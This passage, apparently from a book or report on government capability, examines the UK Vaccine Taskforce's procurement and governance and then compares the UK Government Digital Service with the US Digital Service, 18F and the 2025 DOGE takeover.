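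## Buying before proof under an outside chair: the UK Vaccine Taskforce

The Atomic Energy Commission used outside scientists as advisers while it hired experts of its own. In 2020 the British government gave outsiders a larger role. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor who had never worked in government, chaired the Vaccine Taskforce. She and her colleagues from industry chose which COVID-19 vaccines to recommend to ministers, and the government ordered the vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Public vaccination began on 8 December 2020, less than eight months after the Taskforce's launch.

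Most of the detail comes from two sources. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) examined the Taskforce while it was still signing contracts, and did not judge whether the purchases were good value. Bingham's *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025) is her evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic. It takes much of its material from her own book, defends her record and is often scathing about the civil service.

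### Why the government created it

Some of the work began before the Taskforce existed. In January 2020 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, opened a call for proposals for new vaccines. Vallance had led research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). In February nearly 40 companies, charities, universities and other bodies formed a voluntary group to help the University of Oxford manufacture the vaccine it was developing. The head of the BioIndustry Association, the trade body that organised the group, asked Vallance in late March whether the government could set up a taskforce, according to a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

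Vallance wanted a team that did nothing but develop, buy and manufacture vaccines, separate from the health department, which Bingham thought had based its plans too heavily on influenza and had no close relationships with vaccine companies. The business secretary, Alok Sharma, launched the Taskforce on 17 April inside his own department. Its first staff were a few civil servants who knew little about the drug industry or recent vaccine research. To provide that knowledge, Vallance chaired an advisory board of academics and industry experts, which met every two weeks by video. Bingham joined the board in early April.

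A 2026 government statement credits Vallance with leading the Taskforce, which is accurate for its first month, when he led it with Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer. The Taskforce's end-of-year report (UK Vaccine Taskforce, 2020) names Vallance as its founder and Bingham as its chair from May. Vallance continued to chair the advisory board, and he agreed with Bingham that the government needed a full-time team with industry experience. He deserves much of the credit for the design, but Bingham ran the Taskforce when it chose the vaccines and negotiated most of the deals.

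### Who was in charge

On 5 May the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked Bingham to chair the taskforce at the request of the prime minister, Boris Johnson. She accepted the next day on several conditions. She would report directly to Johnson, work within the business department, and get quick decisions and a dedicated budget. Her term would last six months, and she would approve all communications in advance. She took no salary.

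The government appointed Bingham without an open competition. She had been at university with Johnson, and her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister. She says she did not know Johnson very well and had no political ambitions. Thirty years of investing in new drugs qualified her for the job, and an open competition would have taken time. But skipping one made it harder for the government to answer the accusations of favouritism that followed.

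Johnson asked the Taskforce to secure vaccines for the UK, help distribute them fairly around the world, and prepare the country for future pandemics. He also hoped that the first successful vaccine would have "a British flag on it". Bingham replied that she would look for a safe and effective vaccine wherever it came from.

She set the strategy and recruited the industry experts. Nick Elliott, a Ministry of Defence official with a military background, became director general and recruited people who knew how to work with Whitehall. Neither could commit large sums. Ministers made those decisions, and the business secretary answered to Parliament for them. The department's top civil servant, as its accounting officer, was personally responsible for its spending.

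According to the National Audit Office, a senior responsible owner answered to the accounting officer for the Taskforce's performance. The chair was not accountable to either the business or the health department. This let Bingham concentrate on choosing vaccines, but the government did not settle the senior responsible owner's exact duties until November 2020. By the end of October, it had already signed at least four vaccine contracts. If those purchases had failed, Parliament might have struggled to establish who was responsible for what.

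### From 190 vaccines to seven

When Bingham arrived, officials had already asked a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines to survey those in development and recommend some. Bingham told Elliott that industry experts had to do this work, and gave it to her deputy, Clive Dix, who had run two biotechnology companies she had backed. Dix recruited people with experience of vaccine research, clinical trials and dealing with regulators. Ian McCubbin, who had long worked in drug manufacturing, led a separate team that examined production. These teams gave the Taskforce the expertise to be an informed buyer. A department without the expertise to assess vaccine companies would also struggle to assess a consultant's advice about them.

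About 190 vaccines were in development around the world. The Taskforce first rejected any that could not start clinical trials in 2020, which left around 50. It then considered the likely immune response and whether each company could deliver what it promised, and cut the list to 23. It prioritised 12 of these for due diligence, a detailed check of a company's data and plans, and began commercial negotiations with six companies while continuing to talk to others. (Bingham remembers successive lists of 30, 23 and 15.)

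For each vaccine, Dix's and McCubbin's teams asked whether it was likely to be safe, whether it would work and win approval, and whether the company could make it quickly in large quantities. Price was not an important factor.

At the advisory board's meeting on 3 April, vaccine experts told Bingham that a vaccine already in clinical trials had about a 15 percent chance of working, and that one not yet in trials had a chance of 10 percent or less. Under the formula for parallel approaches given earlier, seven independent vaccines would have a 68 percent chance of producing at least one success if each had a 15 percent chance, and a 52 percent chance if each had a 10 percent chance.

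Six of the seven vaccines that the Taskforce eventually chose targeted the same part of the virus, its spike protein, so a problem with that target could have made all six fail. The Taskforce reduced this risk by choosing four different types of vaccine, including one made from the whole inactivated virus. In June the business department estimated a 26 to 77 percent chance of getting a successful vaccine to the public on schedule.

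| Vaccine | Type | Doses | Agreement by 8 December 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 100 million | Contract, August | UK approval in December 2020 |
| Valneva | Whole inactivated virus | 60 million | Contract, September | Government cancelled the order in 2021; UK approval came later |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | 40 million | Contract, October | UK approval on 2 December 2020 |
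| Novavax | Protein | 60 million | Contract, October | UK approval in February 2022 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 million | Contract, November | Government later bought more |
| GSK–Sanofi | Protein | 60 million | Non-binding, July | Redesigned; UK approval in December 2022 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 million | Non-binding, August | UK approval in May 2021, but not used in the UK |

When Bingham started, the government was inclined to back the Oxford vaccine, order from Moderna, and support a vaccine from Imperial College London. The team's experts rejected the Imperial vaccine because they doubted that anyone could manufacture it on a large scale. They did so even though the prime minister wanted a British success, which suggests that they had real independence.

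Moderna wanted several hundred million dollars in advance but was reluctant to answer questions about production. Dix thought the UK would get few doses from Moderna before the middle of 2021, so the Taskforce placed a small order. Bingham says Dix was right about the delivery dates. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were more open, and the team trusted their plans.

The team's more cautious choice turned out worse. The Taskforce saw the traditional protein vaccine from GSK and Sanofi, the world's two largest vaccine companies, as a reliable fallback. It expected deliveries in the second half of 2021, but mistakes in the vaccine's design and dosing delayed them by a year or more. The Taskforce's expertise helped it avoid poor candidates, but it still needed to buy several vaccines because it could not tell which would succeed.

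### What the contracts promised

The Taskforce usually agreed non-binding terms before signing a contract. For Pfizer, these covered price, volume and delivery dates. In July 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech called to warn that the US government planned to use emergency powers to take all the available doses. To secure its order, the UK had to agree within 24 hours to cover certain legal claims against the companies. Officials had already estimated the possible cost, so Elliott and Maddy McTernan, the chief negotiator, met the deadline. Bingham recalls that the UK was the first country to sign terms with the two companies.

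By 8 December the government had five contracts for 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. Two non-binding agreements would bring the totals to 357 million doses and £3.7 billion. Under the five contracts, the government had agreed to pay £914 million upfront, nearly a third of their expected cost, before the regulator had approved any of the vaccines.

Companies used this at-risk funding for clinical trials and early manufacturing. If the regulator approved a vaccine, the advance counted towards the price. If it did not, one contract provided for a full refund, two for a partial refund and two for no refund. Four of the five contracts gave the UK some form of priority over other customers. None gave it rights to the intellectual property, whereas OSRD had obtained at least a free licence for defence uses.

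The contracts also contained indemnities, promises by the government to pay certain claims if a vaccine harmed someone. Companies had asked for protection against all liability. Ministers refused but agreed to cover a range of specific circumstances, and four of the five contracts set no limit on what the government might have to pay. The £2.9 billion therefore excluded a potentially large cost that nobody could estimate well. Governments that want a company to move unusually fast may have to accept some of this risk, but a cap would have made the commitment easier for Parliament to understand.

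The UK was a fairly small customer. Officials planned for 30 million people at higher risk, while the United States and the European Union could order far more. The Taskforce therefore tried to make the country useful to vaccine companies in other ways. It reserved scarce capacity for filling vials, helped companies find factories, and set up a national register of people willing to join clinical trials. The registration system failed on its first day, 20 July, delaying confirmation emails to more than 150,000 people by 24 hours. By December more than 360,000 people had registered, and Novavax had recruited 15,000 volunteers for a UK trial.

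### Faster decisions on spending

A delegated spending limit is the most a department can commit without approval from the Treasury or another central department. The government raised these limits for the Taskforce and shortened the approval process for larger sums.

| | Usual process | Taskforce process |
|---|---|---|
| Limit before separate Treasury approval | £70 million | £150 million |
| Limit on commercial purchases before Cabinet Office approval | £10 million | £50 million |
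| Time in the department's investment committee | Four weeks | Seven to nine days |
| Final decision on the largest investments | Treasury, then relevant ministers | One panel of four ministers |

The four ministers were the business secretary, the health secretary, the Treasury minister in charge of public spending, and a Cabinet Office minister. Bingham, Elliott and McTernan attended to answer questions. By 8 December the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract. A separate panel of senior officials, which could approve investments of up to £150 million, had met three times to consider proposals worth £165 million.

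For the vaccines, the higher limits probably mattered less than the shorter wait for the investment committee and the chance to get all the ministers' decisions at once. The Treasury raised its limit only in September, after the AstraZeneca contract and most of the preliminary agreements. The vaccine contracts were also too large for the new limit, so they had to go to ministers. The higher limits were more useful for smaller investments.

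Each proposal still needed a full business case, often more than 100 pages long. The business case covered strategy, economics, commercial terms and management but had no section on the science, an omission that Bingham found astonishing. The Treasury approved the Taskforce's overall budget of £5.2 billion in September, three months after the department asked for it. Bingham calls this too slow but acknowledges that it did not hold up the work, because the team could negotiate in the meantime.

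The first cost estimates were little more than guesses. The department had expected to spend an average of £294 million on each of up to 12 vaccines, but it pursued fewer and paid more for each. By November it expected to spend £6.2 billion on buying vaccines and increasing manufacturing capacity. Its estimate of the benefits, £11 billion to £231 billion, was too wide to help anyone choose between vaccines.

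A simpler argument for acting quickly was the economic cost of the pandemic, which the UK Vaccine Taskforce put at £20.8 billion a month. If vaccines averted even one month of that cost, they would repay the £6.2 billion more than three times over. No vaccine could restore the whole economy at once, but the potential savings were so much larger than the spending that paying for some failures was still sensible.

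### Staff and conflicts of interest

By December 2020 the Taskforce had the equivalent of 201.7 full-time staff, of whom 79.9, or 40 percent, came from outside the civil service. Industry advisers introduced some of these outside recruits, and consultancies supplied others through existing government agreements. The Taskforce's expected running cost up to 2022–23 was £91 million.

An eleven-member steering group brought the two sides together three mornings a week. It included Dix and McCubbin from industry, a former diplomat, a specialist in clinical trials, and several officials with experience of contracts and large projects. Bingham says the Taskforce had a strategy and its main specialists within six weeks of her appointment.

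Many of these people had links to the industry they were buying from. Officials examined Bingham's interests before her appointment, and she gave up two outside roles. Her firm agreed that none of its funds would invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was chair. It also stopped an investment trust it managed from buying or selling vaccine shares until a year after she left the post.

The National Audit Office reports that 38 people in the Taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest by December. Bingham says no one was involved with any COVID-19 vaccine company. Both statements could be true, since a register can include past employment and investments in other companies. But the links were close: Pfizer, GSK and Johnson & Johnson had invested in a dementia fund that Bingham's firm managed, and Dix had sold a company to Pfizer and led research at one of the firms that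 became GSK.

These relationships helped the Taskforce get prompt and candid answers, so a rule against them would have excluded many of the people it needed. The number 38 does not show how serious the conflicts were. Ministers made the final decision, which was a useful safeguard against self-interest, but they had little scientific knowledge with which to challenge the experts' recommendations.

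### Criticisms and replies

The most practical criticism was that the Taskforce's senior boards lacked people with experience of running vaccination programmes. Public Health England made this complaint after the Taskforce reorganised in June. Public Health England and NHS England, which would have to deliver the vaccines, had no regular senior representation until September. This mattered because the choice of vaccine affected delivery plans. Pfizer's, for example, needed storage below −60°C and came in packs of 975 doses.

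NHS England told auditors that the Taskforce had consulted it regularly. Bingham says the Taskforce was not responsible for vaccinating people, and that early meetings about vaccination were a distraction because the team had not yet chosen any vaccines. Her argument is reasonable for May, but by July the Taskforce had agreed terms for several vaccines with very different storage needs. The delay does not seem to have done serious damage. In November officials rehearsed deliveries with pizza boxes the size of Pfizer's containers, and vaccination began six days after approval.

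Auditors also criticised the Taskforce for not using a common scoring system, which made it harder to see why it had chosen one vaccine over another. Officials replied that ministers had to decide as information arrived and that they could not compare different types of vaccine directly. Some companies had also been slow to send data or had sent none. A single score could have seemed more precise than it was, and it might have favoured seven similar vaccines over a varied group. A short written explanation for each choice, using the same headings, would have taken little time and made later scrutiny easier.

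In January 2021 Bingham complained to the head of the National Audit Office that the audit had distracted her team at a crucial time and that the auditors lacked specialist skills. The auditors had already postponed the start from July to August 2020 at her request. Auditing a body before it has signed its first contract takes time from busy people, but the audit also gave Parliament an independent account of the advance payments and indemnities while the government could still change its approach.

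Critics also attacked the Taskforce's spending on public relations consultants. Bingham says the department's press office lacked the skills to recruit hundreds of thousands of trial volunteers, and the consultants, Admiral Associates, were already working for the national health research institute. She had no previous connection with the firm, and civil servants handled its contract. The Cabinet Office then blocked paid advertising for the volunteer register, although the budget had included it, so the campaign relied on interviews and articles. Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK, praised the campaign in the Taskforce's end-of-year report, but Bingham had asked him to do the review.

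The manufacturing centre was a clearer disappointment. The government had committed £66 million to the Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire before the pandemic, but construction had not started. In May 2020 the government announced another £93 million to expand it and move its completion from summer 2022 to summer 2021. By August it was clear that the centre would not be fully operational until early 2022, a gain of only two or three months. The government later sold it to Catalent, an American company, which paused work in November 2022 with the building unfinished.

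Bingham says the sale left the UK less prepared for another pandemic, because she knows of no guarantee that the government could use the site in an emergency. The Taskforce had more success with existing facilities. Its buying expertise could speed up a purchase, but not the construction of a complex new building. The Taskforce bought a veterinary vaccine plant in Essex in less than two months and paid for Valneva to expand its factory in Scotland.

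### Closure and the Inquiry's findings

Bingham left in December 2020, and Dix replaced her. Bingham believes that Dix never received a formal letter of appointment, and says that he resigned because he had less authority. The Taskforce moved to the health department, and civil servants ended its relationship with many of the industry experts. In 2022 the government announced that it would close the Taskforce and disperse its functions, and in August of that year volunteers learned that the clinical trials register was also closing. By 2023 the UK Health Security Agency was trying to recover $112.5 million from Novavax.

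In Bingham's view, the government threw away much of what the Taskforce had built. She is especially critical of its decision to rely on mRNA vaccines and cancel the Valneva order shortly before the company announced good trial results. Some waste was inevitable, since a government that buys seven vaccines in case most fail will have more than it needs if several succeed. Her stronger argument is that treating suppliers harshly could make them less willing to take risks for the government in the next emergency. She adds that many later government initiatives were labelled "VTF-like" without copying what had made the Taskforce work.

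The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on vaccines and treatments on 16 April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, its chair, Hallett, called vaccines and treatments two of the success stories of the pandemic and praised the Taskforce's "excellent work". She noted that the UK began vaccinating before any other European country. One study she cited estimated that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023.

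The Taskforce was responsible for only part of that benefit. Hallett also credited decades of earlier research, the country's clinical research system, and the medicines regulator, which reviewed trial data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first the public received, had declined government support for developing it. For that vaccine, the Taskforce mainly contributed an early order, a rapid agreement on indemnities and help preparing for delivery. The UK would eventually have obtained vaccines without the Taskforce, but probably later and in smaller quantities at first.

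The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (July 2026) covers the purchase of protective equipment, ventilators and tests, and offers a comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce. It reports that the government and the devolved administrations bought about £15 billion of protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. They had too few officials with experience of emergency purchasing and had not planned how to use outside advisers. A "High Priority Lane" for offers tended to favour suppliers with connections to the government.

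The Taskforce dealt with a few companies, most of them well known, and an independent regulator checked every vaccine before use. Buyers of protective equipment faced many unfamiliar suppliers and had to take goods immediately. Despite these differences, the findings support the case for bringing specialists into the buying team. They also show that urgency and private-sector contacts alone do not produce good purchases.

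Hallett wants future governments to set up specialist taskforces quickly and to fund a wide range of vaccines before anyone knows which will work. She also recommended a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's ability to develop, buy and manufacture vaccines and treatments. Bingham had asked for something stronger, a permanent pandemic security expert from the private sector who would report to the prime minister. A panel could maintain the government's contacts with industry, but it would not keep a team of negotiators and manufacturing specialists in place. Hallett warned that the country must not let the capability it had in 2020 "wither", but by then the government had closed the Taskforce and sold the manufacturing centre.

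## Small technical teams at the centre of government: the UK and US digital services

The British government set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The US Digital Service followed in the White House in 2014. Both hired programmers and designers from outside government to improve public websites and the systems behind them. GDS was also given a say in what other departments spent on technology, which was more unusual than raising a team's own spending limits, as the government did for the Vaccine Taskforce nine years later. The American team had no power to block spending, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much that power matters.

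### From a letter to GOV.UK

In 2010 the British government's main website for the public was Directgov. Companies used a separate site, Business Link, and departments and agencies ran hundreds more. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, asked the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox to review Directgov. Her helpers included Tom Loosemore and, according to the Government Digital Service, a consulting firm that was already working on its own study.

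In *Directgov 2010 and beyond*, a letter to Maude dated 14 October, Lane Fox (2010) looked beyond the Directgov website to how the whole government could use the internet to serve people and save money. Puffbox's *You say you want a revolution…* (2010) quotes her proposal for a new central team "in absolute control of the overall user experience" on every digital channel. According to the Cabinet Office's *Digital by default proposed for government services*, she estimated that moving 30 percent of the public's dealings with government online could save more than £1.3 billion a year, and moving half could save £2.2 billion. Both figures exclude the cost of building the new services.

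On 23 November 2010, Francis Maude replied that he was inclined to accept everything Martha Lane Fox had proposed but had to consult his colleagues (Maude, 2010, *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter*). He had already told officials to start recruiting a director for digital services. Mike Bracken, previously at the *Guardian*, took that job in July 2011.

By then Loosemore and a small team had built a prototype, Alpha.gov.uk, in about twelve weeks for £261,000. They published it in May 2011 and asked the public to criticise it. The prototype arranged information by what people wanted to do, such as renewing a passport, rather than by department. GDS took shape that spring and formally opened in December. On 17 October 2012 its new site, GOV.UK, replaced Directgov and Business Link. The departments' own sites moved to it over about the next two years.

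GDS took about 18 months to produce something the public relied on, or two years counting from Lane Fox's letter. It could build on Directgov, whose staff were already closing hundreds of websites when Lane Fox began her review. Sarah Richards, who later ran content design for GOV.UK, wrote that her Directgov team had gone around, over and under people to do this. She thought nobody could have published GOV.UK so quickly without Directgov.

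### A minister and a spending control

GDS needed departments to give up websites and contracts they had always managed themselves, and Maude's support was essential for this. He held his post for five years, a long time for a British minister, and was willing to argue with colleagues on the team's behalf.

He also gave GDS control over departments' technology spending. The Cabinet Office gained powers over government IT contracts in 2010, and Maude strengthened them in 2012, according to Computer Weekly. Departments had to send GDS any proposal to spend more than a set amount on technology, and its reviewers could approve it, attach conditions or refuse. Under GDS's *Digital and technology spend control version 6*, the last version of the rules, reviewers had to check that a project followed common standards and did not duplicate something the government already had.

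This made GDS an informed buyer for departments that lacked the skills to judge suppliers' proposals themselves. A supplier might persuade a policy official that a simple website needed a £20 million contract, but GDS reviewers would be harder to persuade because their colleagues had just built GOV.UK.

A GDS review could change a project, as happened with a new system for farm subsidies. The environment department needed the system by 2015 to pay European Union subsidies to farmers in England, and initially planned to rely on a large system from a main supplier. During the approval process, GDS pushed for several smaller contracts, software developed in short stages, and an online application that farmers could complete themselves. In March 2015, weeks before the deadline for claims, the online maps on which farmers marked their fields proved too slow and unreliable, and the payments agency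 went back to paper forms. In December the National Audit Office reported that the programme's cost had risen by 40 percent to £215 million. It also described poor working relationships among the organisations involved and frequent changes of leadership.

Smaller contracts are often a good idea because a department can replace one bad supplier without starting again. But someone then has to make the parts work together, and the farm agency had little experience of that. GDS could insist on a new method without being responsible for running the service afterwards. A central team with this power probably needs to lend a department experienced staff whenever it changes the department's plans.

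### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) puts the reported savings from the spending controls since 2011 at £1.3 billion. An official parliamentary answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, lists most of this by year.

| Financial year | Reported savings from digital and technology controls |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | £365 million, including some savings from redesigned services |
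| 2013–14 | £91 million |
| 2014–15 | £391 million |
| 2015–16 | £339 million |

Government auditors checked these figures, but it is hard to know what departments would have spent without the controls. If a department asks for £50 million and gets £30 million, the government can report a saving of £20 million, even if the department asked for too much or the project later goes over budget. Computer Weekly's *NAO criticises GDS IT savings method* reports that the National Audit Office objected to how GDS calculated its IT savings in 2013–14.

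The reviewers also spent much of their time on small requests. GovTech Review's *UK's GDS gets mixed review in government audit* reports that requests for up to £1 million took 47 percent of the time GDS spent on controls in 2015–16 but produced 1 percent of the savings, or about £3.4 million. Raising the threshold would have freed that time for larger projects.

GDS had mixed results with services too. In 2012 it chose 25 services to redesign from start to finish as examples for the rest of government. By 2015 it could show that the expected benefits exceeded the costs for only 12 of them. The auditors credited GDS with changing how government approached technology, but they found its role unclear as it grew. Departments were confused about its part in checking major programmes, and some of its guidance overlapped.

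#### Verify

GDS's best-known failure was GOV.UK Verify, a system that let people prove their identity online. The user chose a private company, such as a bank or a credit agency, which compared their details with passports, driving licences and financial records, then confirmed their identity to the department running the service. The government paid the companies for this. Users could sign in the same way to any service that had joined.

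GDS expected 25 million people to use Verify by 2020. In March 2019 the National Audit Office reported that 3.6 million had signed up, 14 percent of the target. The companies could confirm the identity of only 48 percent of the people who tried, compared with the 90 percent GDS had expected. Among people claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, the rate was 38 percent. By the end of 2018 the government had spent at least £154 million, or about £43 for each person signed up.

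Many people, especially those on low incomes, did not have enough financial records for the companies to check. Departments had little reason to join Verify when it would turn away half of their users, and the tax authority kept its own system. Because few services used Verify, people had little reason to sign up. A minister's support and a spending control could stop a department from building a rival system, but they could not solve these problems.

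The government closed Verify in 2023. GDS's replacement for it, GOV.UK One Login, now has more than 23 million users, according to GDS. This is close to the number GDS had hoped Verify would reach by 2020.

### More money, less power

Maude left the Cabinet Office in May 2015, and Bracken left GDS a few months later. GDS still received £455 million later that year to cover the next four years, more than half of it for shared systems that any department could use.

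GDS's authority over technology spending later weakened. In March 2017, *GDS chief Kevin Cunnington sets out future of Whitehall's tech spend controls* (Hill, 2017) reported that the new head of GDS wanted to review only about 30 percent of projects, relying on regular contact with departments instead of fixed spending limits. Departments could later approve most of their own routine technology spending, Civil Service World reported. In a speech reported in ITPro's *Government-as-a-platform is 'dead' declares former GDS head Francis Maude*, Maude complained that GDS was becoming "sidelined and underpowered". He had created GDS and was defending it, but he was right that it had lost power. In 2021 the controls moved from GDS to a new Central Digital and Data Office.

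In 2024 a new government moved both bodies and a small AI team from the Cabinet Office to the science department, Say reports in *Government digital functions move to DSIT*. In January 2025 it merged them into an enlarged GDS, which Trendall reports was to take back the spending controls. The government abolished those controls on 1 April 2026.

The Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025) gives the reasons for reforming the controls. Between January and October 2025, departments submitted about 2,400 digital cases, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the departments' own experts approved about 1,900 of them (79 percent) without conditions. Departments had hired specialists since 2010, so departmental and GDS experts were often approving the same project. The tax authority's eight technology programmes had up to 40 approval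 and review points with central bodies, of which GDS was one. One programme had to wait at least two months after agreeing terms with its supplier before it could award the contract.

The delays were a good reason to simplify the process, but the approval rate is weaker evidence that the controls were useless. Departments may have prepared better proposals because they knew outside engineers would read them. About 500 cases did not receive unconditional approval, and a few changes to very large contracts could have justified the work.

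According to the *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), departments make most of these decisions themselves under the new system. They must add any planned digital spending above £5 million to a list that GDS and the Treasury can see. GDS advises on the riskiest projects, and the Treasury still approves those above a department's delegated spending limit.

It will be hard to tell whether this saves money. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained in *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) that the government had inadequate data on its digital spending. The government replied that its financial systems could not produce yearly figures, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

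GDS moved again in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) placed GDS in an expanded culture department and gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI in public services. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised this split because the science department had been able to consider AI alongside the government's wider digital strategy. *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform* (Horton, 2026) had reported a £117.2 million increase in GDS's funding for 2026–27, but GDS had lost its veto and no longer belonged to the department at the centre of government.

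### Repairing HealthCare.gov

The American service grew out of the failed launch of HealthCare.gov in October 2013. Only six people enrolled on the first day. The White House asked Jeffrey Zients, a former budget official, to lead the repair. Todd Park, the government's chief technology officer, helped bring in a few outside engineers, including Mikey Dickerson from Google, who specialised in keeping large websites running.

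The engineers kept most of the existing contractors, who knew the code. They first improved the monitoring, because nobody could see which parts of the site were failing. The agency had tried to coordinate dozens of contractors itself, but now gave that job to one of them. Dickerson ran daily meetings at which the people who knew most about a problem did the talking, whatever their rank, and nobody was allowed to spend time assigning blame. The group worked on the most urgent faults first.

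By 1 December they had made more than 400 fixes. The average response time had fallen from eight seconds to less than one, and the error rate from 6 percent to below 1 percent. About eight million people had chosen insurance plans through the federal and state sites by the end of the first enrolment period in spring 2014.

The outside engineers could achieve so much in about six weeks partly because the contractors had already written most of the code and could correct it once someone told them what to fix first. The engineers could judge the contractors' work, which the agency had been unable to do when it launched the site. They also had the president's attention, so officials and companies responded to them.

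### Tours of duty

President Obama's administration created the US Digital Service in August 2014, with Dickerson as its head, to make this kind of help available before a crisis. It was part of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that prepares the federal budget. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped to design the service, told Michigan Public (2025) that it was meant to help agencies meet the public's rising expectations of digital services. Some of the people who had repaired HealthCare.gov joined, so the core of the team had already worked together. The site's second enrolment period opened in November, only three months after the service was founded, without a similar failure.

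Recruits served a "tour of duty", a fixed term after which most returned to private work. Fortune (2025) reports that these tours usually lasted two years and attracted people from companies such as Google and Amazon. Small teams of engineers, designers and policy experts worked inside agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

A special hiring authority let the US Digital Service hire people directly for temporary posts of up to four years. Federal agencies normally have to advertise a job, score the applicants under civil service rules and choose from the top of the list. Direct hiring let working engineers judge whether an applicant could do the job, and because the posts were temporary, applicants did not have to commit to a government career.

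Short terms brought in people with recent experience but also created constant work for recruiters. With two-year terms, an office of 200 has to replace about 100 people every year to stay the same size. A hiring freeze will quickly shrink it, even if nobody is dismissed.

The US Digital Service could offer an agency free expert help and use its position in the White House to get a meeting, but it had no veto over spending and so could not stop a bad contract. It therefore worked best where an agency's leaders wanted help or the White House insisted.

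A separate team, 18F, started in March 2014 in the General Services Administration, which buys supplies and manages buildings for the government. It was named after the agency's address at 18th and F Streets in Washington. Other agencies hired 18F to build software or help them choose a contractor, and paid for its time.

| | UK Government Digital Service | US Digital Service | 18F |
|---|---|---|---|
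| Original home | Cabinet Office | White House budget office | General Services Administration |
| Who paid | Mainly central funding | Mainly central funding | The agencies that hired it |
| Main source of influence | Minister's support and spending controls | White House support | Agencies' willingness to pay |

Charging agencies fees tested whether they valued 18F's work, but 18F struggled to cover its costs. In October 2016 the General Services Administration's inspector general reported that 18F had lost $31.7 million since its launch. Staff were spending more than half their time on work that nobody paid for. Some of that work, such as design standards for federal websites, was useful to many agencies, but no single agency had a reason to pay for it.

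Customers were satisfied with both teams. In a 2016 GAO survey, project managers gave the Digital Service an average of 4.67 out of 5 and 18F 4.38. But the auditors wanted both teams to do more to assess their results. They also found problems in how the Digital Service coordinated with agencies' chief information officers, who are legally responsible for their agencies' technology. These officers could easily see a team sent by the White House as a threat, even if it had no veto.

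### The 2025 takeover

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump signed an order renaming the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, which kept its initials. DOGE stood for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting effort led in practice by the businessman Elon Musk. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) explains that the order moved the service out of the budget office and placed a temporary organisation inside the service to carry out the president's programme. The temporary organisation was to end on 4 July 2026, but the renamed service had no end date.

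Some staff hoped at first that the newcomers would be useful allies. One told Scripps News (*Inside DOGE's 'hostile takeover' of the US Digital Service*) that "in many ways, the new folks look like us". But DOGE was mainly interested in cancelling contracts and reducing the workforce. Its members re-interviewed existing employees about their jobs, and about 40 people lost their posts in February. Schwartz's *Amy Gleason* reports that nearly two dozen more resigned together later that month. They wrote that they could "no longer honor" their oaths to the Constitution under DOGE.

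In the early hours of 1 March 2025, the General Services Administration told 18F's roughly 90 employees that it was eliminating the team. Agencies lost 18F's help in the middle of their projects, even though they had been paying for it.

GAO identified 206 people who worked for DOGE in the White House offices between January 2025 and January 2026, and at least 128 had left by the end of that period. The 206 included Musk's recruits and older staff, so these figures do not show how much of the original team remained. Defense One (2026) reports that 127 of the 206 had the job title of digital expert or consultant.

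The US DOGE Service still exists in late 2026, and much of its work resembles what it did before. Its acting head, Amy Gleason, described its purpose as making government easier to use (Government Executive, 2026). She had cited online passport renewal and veterans' benefits as achievements. One former engineer said it was "laughable" for the service to claim a legacy from projects begun under earlier leaders (Nextgov/FCW, *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government*, 2026). The service is again hiring people for two-year terms, and one of its directors told FedScoop that it had about 90 employees and was growing.

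*DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) reports that the White House asked for $35 million for the service in its latest budget, and that Gleason has taken another job in a health agency. Several former DOGE members work at the National Design Studio, a separate temporary office that now redesigns government websites under the White House chief of staff.

The US government is also trying to rebuild technical staff across its agencies. About 20,000 technology workers left the federal government in 2025, according to NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* (2026). The Tech Force, a new programme offering two-year posts, aimed to hire 1,000 people. In *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, Robles (2026) reported in November that about 500 had started, which is one for every 40 technology workers who left.

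### The risk of a single sponsor

Both services started quickly because each had a powerful sponsor and neither needed a new law. Maude could tell officials to begin recruiting within six weeks of Lane Fox's letter, and the Treasury could lend GDS its power over spending. Obama's officials could set up the Digital Service inside the president's own budget office. But a later minister could withdraw the spending controls just as easily, and Trump could rename the American service and change its mission on his first day. According to GAO's report, Gleason told a court in 2025 that the service had "no independent statutory basis".

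Congress debated for months before passing the laws that created NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission. Those laws gave the agencies duties that a president could not remove by order, and abolishing the Commission took another act of Congress. Such laws give only partial protection, because a government can keep an agency and still lose its experts. NOTUS reports that NASA lost about a quarter of its workforce in the recent cuts.

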